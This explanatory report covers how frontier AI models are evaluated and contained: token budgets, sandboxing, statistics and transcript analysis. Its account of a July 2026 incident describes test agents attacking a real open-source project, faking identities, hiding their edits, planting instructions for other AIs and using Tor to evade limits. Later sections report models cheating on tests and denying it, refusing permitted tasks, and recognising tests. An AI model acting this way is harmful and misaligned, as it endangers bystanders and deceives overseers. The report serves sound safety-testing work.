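The largest effect is on estimates of *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which uses an 80% chance, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about two hours to about 14. The trend in progress among models released over the previous year also looked about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is probably rough, since an earlier AISI estimate had only six tasks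 of eight hours or more. The increase itself is easier to trust, because longer tasks need more tokens and so a low cap cuts them off first.

Results outside hacking are mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used Inspect to run six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five other benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them it was told after each submission whether it was right, and in the other five it was not. An attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct.

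| Benchmark | Highest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

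The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains in software engineering are small mostly because they are measured from the 7 or 16 million tokens that some testers already allow on these benchmarks, and most of the improvement comes before that. AISI states that performance there rose about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the exception, with almost no gain from a budget 600 times larger.

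Feedback accounts for part of the improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and nine when it did not. Such feedback is realistic in hacking, because an agent that tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works. But a person with a difficult medical question can't tell the model whether each answer is right, so a test that does will overstate how useful the model would be.

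A single attempt is affordable even with a large token budget. With a budget of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. The 240 attempts in the company's comparison would therefore cost about $2,400, although testing several prompts would multiply that.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts capped at $1 each produce two successes, at $50 per success. A $5 cap produces 25 successes at $20 each, and a $20 cap produces 40 at $50 each. The $5 cap has the lowest cost per success, which is roughly what an attacker would pay. But it is a poor choice for finding the limit of the agent's ability, because the $20 cap produced 15 more successes.

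McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring performance at a range of token budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. If a model's score is still rising at the highest budget, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. In their data, the scores of all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones, and the newest of the ten dates from April 2026, so a cap that was adequate then may well be too low now.

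### Debugging the test

Both guides treat debugging as part of running a test. The evaluator starts with a few items, reads the transcripts, fixes any problems and only then runs the full test.

Some faults lower a model's scores. The model may refuse without saying so clearly, or misread the required answer format. A hosting company may serve a compressed version that performs worse than the original. To catch these faults, the Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps.

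Cheating inflates scores. NIST defines it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it actually works. For instance, an agent may look up the answer online or delete the check that its code fails. CAISI's staff use AI models to search transcripts for cheating. They found it best to start with broad criteria that flagged far too much, then narrow them by hand. The models were more accurate when given the intended solution to compare with the agent's. Clear rules for agents also helped. One old prompt forbade agents from looking up any additional information about a software flaw, though a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. The new rule allows agents to download the source code but forbids them from looking up ready-made attacks.

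A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators can report cases in which the model writes that the prompt seems to be a test, but they have no established way to measure how often it infers this without writing it.

### What the Network's guide leaves out

The Network's guide excludes tests of agents, red-teaming, tests of behavioural tendencies (what a model is likely to do, rather than what it can do) and human uplift studies. It also excludes building new tests, interpreting results and assessment by specialists.

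Those exclusions cover most of what the company needs to know about the coding model. An auditor who relied on the guide alone could report that the model correctly answers 85% of a set of questions about network security. That figure would not show whether the agent can break into a network, whether the safeguards would stop a criminal from using it, whether it would exceed its instructions on the company's own systems, or how much the model would help a novice.

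Much of the advice still applies to agents, particularly on purpose, separate item sets and debugging, but the auditor will need other sources for the rest. The American draft covers both models and agents. The Network refers evaluators to that draft and several other sources on matters such as the design of the program around the model and the set-up of the sandbox. One of those sources is an example protocol from METR, which matches the token budget to each task. CAISI issued a draft on uplift in November, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An auditor of the coding model therefore has to combine one finished guide that excludes agents with two American drafts that may still change. The Network plans to cover agents next.

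## Containing AI agents during tests

Testing an AI agent can damage real systems, whereas a badly designed quiz only gives a misleading score. In an agent test, the software runs the commands that the model writes, which could include a command to delete a folder on the machine running it.

Engineers have long isolated untrusted code, meaning code whose behavior they can't vouch for, and an agent's commands are untrusted too. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, testers can't easily predict which tools an agent will need, how skilled it will be or whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it. At the time, AISI worried most about agents accidentally damaging the testers' own infrastructure. AISI built its own sandboxes because existing ones were too limited. Some could run Python safely but cut the agent off from files or the internet, which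 rules out many realistic tasks.

### How the toolkit isolates an agent

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it, so testers can keep the scoring code and their credentials for the model provider out of the agent's reach. AISI's staff acknowledged that a sandboxed agent might one day try to attack Inspect through the channel that carries these commands, and were considering defences.

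AISI's written protocol describes isolation along three axes:

- *Tooling* is the set of tools the agent gets, and especially whether it can run code at all.
- *Host* isolation stops the agent from escaping to, or damaging, the machine that runs the sandbox.
- *Network* isolation limits which other systems the agent can contact, including the internet.

The toolkit consists of three add-ons for Inspect. Docker Compose, the easiest to start with, runs the agent in *containers*, which are walled-off areas that share the core of the host's operating system. The Kubernetes add-on also uses containers, but it can build more complicated environments and start or stop containers as demand changes. The Proxmox add-on, for high-risk tests, runs the agent in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that has its own operating system and doesn't share the host's core. AISI has since added virtual machines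 rented from Amazon, and an independent developer has contributed an add-on that controls individual commands and file operations. AISI has also published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of containers. It runs inside a second, hardened sandbox.

A tester has to set each axis separately, because a virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the host well but does not protect anyone else on the internet.

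### Matching isolation to the risk

AISI intends its protocol to help a technical lead and a senior manager agree on settings for each test. The company with the coding model might plan two tests at opposite ends of the range.

| | Low-risk test | High-risk test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix 200 bugs in small Python programs | Break into a simulated company network |
| Safeguards | On | Off, to measure full ability |
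| Tools | Python and a file editor | A command line and hacking tools installed in advance |
| Host | A container on a machine that holds no company data | Virtual machines on separate hardware, wiped after each run |
| Network | None | The simulated network only |
| Supervision | Someone reads a sample of transcripts afterwards | A monitor follows each run and can stop it |

In the bug-fixing test, the worst likely outcome is a broken container, which Inspect replaces at the start of the next run. An engineer can set this up in an afternoon. The hacking test takes much longer to build, and its precautions would be a waste of money for bug-fixing. But relying on a container alone for the hacking test would be reckless, because the testers have told the model to attack computers and switched off the filters that might stop it.

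Cutting off the internet makes a hacking test less realistic, because a human attacker would look up software flaws and download tools. A model that fails offline might succeed with a connection. Testers can install the tools a model is likely to need in advance, allow access to a few approved sites, or allow full internet access. Until the summer of 2026, AISI allowed full access in its hacking tests.

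Information can also leak into a sandbox. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, its staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform and took steps to hide where it was. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent still identified the Institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of their research. Knowing who runs its sandbox gives an agent a good clue that it is in a test.

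### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI disclosed this a week later in its *Incident Report* and an accompanying technical paper.

The staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The incident report is inconsistent about the number of challenges, since one passage describes a single challenge run 122 times and another describes two ranges. The technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), confirms that the 122 attempts were "on two of AISI's cyber challenges".

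In ten of those runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This is a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted the malicious change and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

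As part of the same effort, the agent sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. It also planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts.

The runs were therefore not independent, and some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may have gone wrong partly because an earlier one had. The clean record of the other five models is also weaker evidence than it looks. They had about nine runs each on average, and a model that acts this way in one run out of ten would still have a 39% chance of nine clean runs.

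Nobody was watching the agents live, but on the morning of 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round some restrictions on GitHub. Within minutes the testers began reviewing its actions, and they soon found the malicious change. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, then searched all the runs with software and by hand. If the agent had not used Tor, its traffic might have looked like any other permitted visit to GitHub, and AISI could have learned of the attack much later, perhaps from the maintainer.

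AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though its staff admit that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. Apart from the maintainer, a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's own controls stopped neither attempt.

### Deliberate choices and failures

The agents ran in virtual machines, which kept them separate from AISI's other systems. None escaped from the sandbox or tried to. They reached the internet because AISI had given them access to it.

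AISI's staff made three relevant choices on purpose:

- They opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would.
- They switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, in order to measure the models' full ability. Many evaluators did the same.
- They did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. With models trained to behave well, it had not been clear that they needed to.

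In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that it had to go outside the task's scope to solve the challenge. AISI's staff think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had all the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly, so this can't be the whole explanation. AISI also had no monitoring designed to follow tests as they ran.

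The most serious failure was probably one of judgement. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it concedes that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as they improved. It already had fine-grained network controls in all its other tests, so models had the least restricted network access in the tests where AISI asked them for the most dangerous behaviour with the filters off.

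### Why Mythos 5 attacked

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to see them that way, the incident would mostly show that the test was confusing. Three months later, AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether it had good reason.

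The researchers summarized the agent's record up to the point where it was about to submit its malicious change. They edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated fake results for its commands so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack was in scope and would harm a real person.

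After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and harmful. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this comparison, all except Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in cases where, if asked, they would have said that attacking would hurt real people.

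AISI chose not to prohibit such attacks, but the result suggests a ban in July might well have helped. An explicit ban cut the attacks from every sample to 12% of samples, and a model might give a ban more weight in the original instructions than in a summary. But with only 25 samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% is too high for a tester who plans hundreds of runs.

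Mythos 5 had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but human programmers who use Claude keep the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used the most, even more than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors.

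The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning that the model tends to reach whichever conclusion lets it carry on. They think its motive is to complete the assigned task, but their evidence is indirect because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit thought about harming real people or systems, so there was often no reasoning about harm to distort.

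In a second experiment, the team tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
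| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros probably have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack seemed likely to fail, so it might attack where success looked easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for holding back, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the later models' apparent improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising tests.

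These findings all rely on what the models wrote about themselves, which nobody can independently verify. The finding that Mythos 5 attacks in situations where it calls the attack harmful is the most reliable, because it comes from comparing the model's answers with its actions and doesn't require its reasoning to be honest.

### What AISI changed

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI has made all three, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency.

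The first change was to internet access. Hacking tests used to connect agents to the internet by default, but testers must now justify a connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in these tests.

AISI also introduced monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test. A model's reasoning can mislead monitors that read it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors, which checked transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed an earlier incident with Mythos 5 because the model's bad arguments made its actions look legitimate. Monitoring network traffic doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its actions, and unusual traffic led to the agent's discovery in July.

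Third, AISI's staff now design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit, and they limit in advance what it could do if it did. They also planned extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route, which should catch errors like the misconfigured prompt.

AISI described all this as a first phase. It resumed most of its testing that week. In August it had also begun auditing past tests for similar behaviour that it might have missed. That audit matters because AISI had routinely allowed open internet access in its hacking tests, and nobody had watched those runs live either. METR is to review the July incident independently, and AISI was sharing the transcripts with it in October.

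### Realism against containment

AISI's staff want to keep their hacking tests realistic while controlling them more tightly. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because agents need much less internet access than an open connection gives them. AISI had opened the connection mainly so that agents could download tools. A read-only copy of the usual software libraries would have met much of that need without letting agents open accounts or write to strangers.

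A list of approved sites, like the one CAISI uses, is a looser form of containment. Its value depends on what agents can do on each site. A list that let agents post to GitHub would not have stopped the supply-chain attack.

Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI now gives its most advanced models a stored copy of the web during training instead of live access. For a hacking test, the main drawback of a stored copy is that it goes out of date. An agent could not look up a flaw published yesterday, so the result might understate what an attacker could do today.

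Testers can also simulate the whole outside world, with fake websites and fake people. This is the safest way to test whether a model would attack a bystander, but the model may detect the simulation. In the 100 simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may not carry over to a real network. A model that detects a simulation might behave worse than usual, because nobody can get hurt, or better, because someone may be checking its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. This seems right, because Mythos 5 wrote that a real person was not real.

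A sensible way to test the company's coding model would be to start offline, with tools installed in advance, and read the failed runs. If many runs failed for lack of a particular tool or document, the testers could add it and run the test again. They would need a live connection only if runs still failed for lack of information they couldn't supply in advance, and they could then allow access to specific sites while someone watched.

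### Copying AISI's setup

AISI helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, adopt its sandboxes. AISI reports that other government institutions also use the toolkit.

The incident is little reason to drop the software, which kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems. The danger is in copying AISI's configuration, because a team that copied its hacking setup from before July would also have copied the open internet connection. A team also can't assume that a network it meant to close is closed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed similar incidents, and in four of Anthropic's, the model had been told it was offline when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Before each series of runs, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails.

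The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, advises organisations that run this kind of test to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also advises them to give agents only short-lived passwords that staff can quickly cancel, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards, a risk illustrated by the three attacks in 25 samples.

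A small institute would probably find the shutdown hardest to match. AISI had a security team that noticed odd traffic and colleagues who could stop every run within an hour, yet the agents had been active for up to three days. If a team of two engineers leaves a test running over a weekend, there may be nobody to receive the alert. Until someone can, the team would be wise to run hacking tests offline and state in its results that the agent had no internet access, so readers know the score may be too low.

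## Checking what the scores mean

A test can finish safely and still produce a misleading score. The margin of error may be wider than the testers think, or the autograder may favour one of the models. A run may also fail because a tool is broken, or succeed because the model cheated. AISI has published software for finding each of these problems, and most of it works with Inspect.

### Why 200 runs may count as 36

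Suppose the company runs its coding agent ten times on each of 20 hacking tasks, and half of the 200 runs succeed. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 43% to 57%.

But an agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so the tenth run on a task adds much less information than the first. The *within-task correlation*, ρ, measures how alike runs of the same task are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if the agent either always or never solves each task. With *m* runs per task, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). For ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √5.5, or about 2.3. The 200 runs then contain about as much information as 36 independent ones, so the standard error is about 8.3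 points and the interval runs from 34% to 66%.

Repeating each task more often would barely reduce the standard error. A hundred runs per task would require ten times as many runs and reduce it only to 7.9 points, whereas spreading the original 200 runs over 40 tasks would reduce it to 6.1.

These figures apply if the company wants to know about hacking tasks of this kind in general. For these 20 tasks alone, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, because the choice of tasks no longer adds uncertainty. But criminals will attempt other tasks too, so the larger figure is usually the one to report.

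### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, introduced AISI's software for analysing results with this layered structure, in which runs belong to tasks and tasks belong to wider subjects. In simple form, the statistical model has two lines:

successes on task *j* ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ)

log(*p*ⱼ/(1 − *p*ⱼ)) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The first line treats the *n* runs of a task as tosses of a coin that comes up "success" with probability *p*. The second line lets that probability vary from task to task around a common average. The logarithm is needed because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a normal distribution has no limits. μ represents the agent's overall ability, and σ measures how much the tasks differ. A large σ corresponds to a high within-task correlation.

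The method is Bayesian, so the user first states which values of μ and σ are plausible. These assumptions are called *priors*. The software combines them with the results to produce a *credible interval*, which contains the true value with a stated probability if the model and the priors are right.

Since all the tasks share μ and σ, the estimate for each one also depends on the other tasks' results, which is called *partial pooling*. In a closely related model with the numbers from the 20-task example, a task with ten successes in ten runs gets an estimated success rate of 95%. A task with two successes in two runs gets only 83%, because two runs are weak evidence and the tasks average 50%.

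Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES particularly for tests with fewer than about 20 results per group, where ordinary comparisons of averages become unreliable. However, two of their three demonstrations had thousands of items. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all the items would be about 78%, because most are reasoning items. HiBayES put overall performance halfway between the two subjects, but a tester could get nearly the same figure by averaging 47 and 84. In the second, a comparison with GPT-4o, HiBayES found much the same differences as ordinary tests did. The third, which used an agent benchmark with ten runs per task, is closer to what the company needs. AISI's *HiBayES*, a shorter account of the work, reports that in that demonstration the method coped with tasks that models always or never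 solved.

Priors need to be chosen carefully when data are scarce. In the first demonstration, the prior implied that coding and reasoning scores would differ by only a few points. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh it, but 200 runs might not be, and the interval would then be too narrow. Luettgau and colleagues advise users to check what their priors imply before fitting the model.

Their rule for declaring two models equally good looks unsafe, because it treats them as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model tested on five tasks might have an interval from 20% to 80%, which would contain almost any other model's. A better method is to decide beforehand what difference would be negligible, then check whether the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit in either direction.

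The tasks may not be independent either. If six of the 20 rely on the same software flaw, the company has fewer than 20 separate pieces of evidence. Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* groups prompts by similarity before estimating a score. On tests of resistance to attack, this reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

### Stopping a test early

Most tests run each task a fixed number of times, so an agent that has solved a task nine times out of nine still attempts it a tenth time. AISI's optstop package can skip a task's remaining runs based on the results so far, using an Inspect feature described in AISI's *Early Stopping*.

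The package recalculates the credible interval as results arrive, and *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives two rules for stopping a test early. The precision rule stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a width the user chooses, such as five percentage points. The stabilisation rule stops it when the interval is barely shrinking. Both rules apply to single tasks and to groups of tasks. If neither condition is met, the test runs to its planned end.

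A tester needs to know which rule stopped the test. In the 20-task example, the package's default 97% interval would be about 36 points wide after ten runs per task, and further reruns would never bring it below about 34. So the precision rule with a five-point target could never stop this test, but the stabilisation rule could, and the tester might then assume that the score was precise. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes stabilisation as the point where the data has "nothing more to tell us", but that is true only of more runs on the same tasks, since new tasks would still narrow the interval.

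Early stopping is riskiest when success is rare. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 61% chance of failing 50 runs in a row, and a tester who stopped there would conclude that it couldn't do the task. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, which delays stopping.

Pilditch tried the package in nine settings, each with about 200 items run ten times. It cut the number of planned runs by 57–97% and changed no score by more than 2.2 percentage points. The reduction was 59–84% for pass/fail tests and 93–97% for tests with continuous scores, so Pilditch suggests using graded or continuous scores where the task allows. That advice is doubtful for hacking tests, because giving partial credit usually requires an autograder, which can make mistakes, while checking for a captured flag usually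 doesn't.

The savings may also be smaller for agents. All nine settings used question-answering or writing benchmarks, and a company that can run each task only three times has less to cut. In separate simulations of pass/fail scores, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Items also have to come in random order, and Inspect doesn't shuffle them by default. A test that began with its easiest tasks could stop before it reached the hard ones.

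AISI suggests trying optstop first on a finished test, then in "shadow mode", in which the test runs in full and the package records when it would have stopped.

### Testing the autograder

The company also asks its model for written attack plans, which an autograder marks from 1 to 10. Testers usually check an autograder by having a person mark some of the same answers and measuring how closely the two agree. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues object in *Skewed Score* (2025) that such measures don't distinguish random errors from consistent bias. An autograder that always gives two points too few would agree poorly with a person, but a tester could correct it by adding two points.

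Their framework is a statistical model of all the marks together. In simple form:

score = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the model + extra effect of that grader marking that model

Suppose a person and an autograder give these average marks:

| | Company's model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 7 | 6 |
| Autograder | 6.5 | 4.5 |

On average, the autograder scores the models one point lower than the person does. It also puts the company's model two points ahead, compared with the person's one, so it favours that model by a point. The harshness doesn't affect which model comes out ahead, but the favouritism could. If the autograder belongs to the same family as the company's model, the favouritism may be *self-bias*, a tendency to give higher marks to similar models. Inspect has the model under test mark its own answers by default, which creates a risk of self-bias.

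*Length bias* could produce the same pattern if the company's model writes longer answers and the autograder prefers them. Testers can separate the two explanations by including answer length in the statistical model. They can also use the framework to check whether graders disagree mainly on certain questions, and whether a grader's preferences are circular (it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A).

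Dubois and colleagues used only simulated marks, so their paper demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how biased real autograders are. In one simulation, agreement between the graders was worse than chance, but it improved greatly once the researchers removed consistent differences in strictness.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that many evaluators calculate statistics directly from raw autograder scores. Having a person re-mark a small sample of answers allows a rough correction. Suppose the autograder passes 60% of 1,000 answers, and a person re-marks 100 of them at random and finds that it wrongly passed 12 and wrongly failed four. The autograder overstates the pass rate by about eight points, so the corrected figure is 52%. With only 100 checks, the correction could be off by about eight points either way.

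### What a pass rate can hide

In October 2025, AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reported on 6,390 attempts at 71 private hacking tasks, made by agents built on nine models. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel.

One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Another set off the model provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several gave up easily on hard tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said the task was impossible with the information provided. The testers had told the agents to call a tool on every turn, but two agents did so less than half the time.

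A pass rate counts each of these as an ordinary failure, though they need different responses. The company might rerun the refused tasks with safeguards off, or rewrite the instructions for an agent that ignores its tools. Software faults like those in Inspect Evals can also lower scores.

### Searching transcripts with Inspect Scout

AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout to search thousands of transcripts at once. It runs *scanners*, small programs that each look for one thing. A scanner may match words or ask an AI model to judge a passage. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, Scout comes with several scanners, including ones for refusals, for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and for calls to tools that don't exist.

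*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use Scout. The analyst states the purpose, organises the logs, reads some of them, turns the purpose into a precise question, builds a scanner, checks the scanner against human judgement and then uses the results. The paper has co-authors from CAISI, METR and Princeton. CAISI staff also influenced Scout's features, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

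The paper's main example began with surprisingly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The researchers read some of the failed runs and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. Their first search, for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", found a few refusals but missed many others because models word refusals in many ways.

The researchers then wrote instructions for an AI scanner with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. The scanner had to read whole transcripts, because a model may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials on 10 or 20 transcripts, it sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers clarified its instructions. They also recommend having a scanner cite the relevant lines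 and explain its reasons before grading, since scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

The human check has to include transcripts that the scanner did not flag. Suppose the scanner flags 40 of 400 runs as refusals, and a person confirms 30 of them. The person also reads 60 of the other 360 and finds three more refusals, which suggests that the scanner missed about 18 in all. So 75% of its flags are right, but it finds only about 63% of refusals, and the estimated total is about 48 refusals, not 40.

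In the Cybench example, one of the researchers did the labelling because identifying refusals seemed fairly objective. That is reasonable for a flat refusal, but an indirect refusal can look much like giving up. A second labeller who hadn't seen the scanner's answers would have been an easy safeguard. Testers should repeat the check whenever they change the model behind the scanner, because another model may apply the same instructions differently.

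### Following one long run with Transect

Scout's results are harder to combine when a single run lasts for days and the main agent hands work to dozens of other agents. In October 2026 AISI released Transect, which builds on Scout and arranges its results on a timeline. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into five stages: loading the run, choosing which attempts to study, scanning them, storing the results in tables and producing a report. Readers can click from any label in the report to the passage it is based on.

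Some of Transect's scanners only extract recorded facts, such as how many tokens each step used. Others use an AI model to label what the agent was doing. The tester writes one list of labels for a whole family of tests, which makes it harder to adjust the labels afterwards to suit a conclusion. Transect can also have the model label everything several times and show where the labels differ.

In the case study, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research and write a machine-learning paper from a brief. The agent and its helpers generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in delegated work. The timeline opens with a long stretch spent mostly on permissions and other practical problems. Drafting and reviewing the paper took about three quarters of the tokens used for new work, while devising a solution took only about 22,000. Transect labelled two of the main agent's 580 outputs as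 forming hypotheses.

This imbalance might not have been visible in the finished paper. The researchers also could not confirm 18 of the 46 works it cited in public registries, compared with four of 69 for a human-written paper on the same problem.

The labels are less certain than the token counts. Each output got only one main label, so a hypothesis formed in the middle of debugging would not show up. Opus 4.7 also labelled its own outputs. It gave the same label all five times for 82% of them, but Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that consistent labels can still be wrong and that experts would have to label the run independently to test them. Until they do, the timeline is best used to decide which parts of a run to read.

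### Cheating in AISI's hacking tests

On 21 July 2026, a few days before the incident in its hacking tests began, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it, although AISI had not asked any of them to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. Models were allowed to hack the target machine, but searching the internet for the solution, attacking the machine that ran the test and probing the test software for the answer counted as cheating.

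AISI used an AI model to search the transcripts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these as minimum figures because its search may have missed some cases. The order of the models is also uncertain. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three points either way, even if the runs were independent. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

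CAISI's rates are far lower, but they count only runs that succeeded because of cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports at least 0.3% on Cybench, 0.1–0.2% for each kind of cheating on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench.

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. A scanner therefore has to examine what the model did as well as what it wrote.

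AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. As far as they know, no model has cheated successfully in their published results, but they can't rule out a cheat that nobody noticed.

### How to score a run with cheating

AISI doesn't give a scoring rule. In the 20-task example, suppose reviewers find cheating in 24 of the 200 runs, and ten of those runs succeeded only because of it. The agent's score depends on what the evaluator does with them:

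| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Count the ten as successes | 100/200 = 50% |
| Count the ten as failures | 90/200 = 45% |
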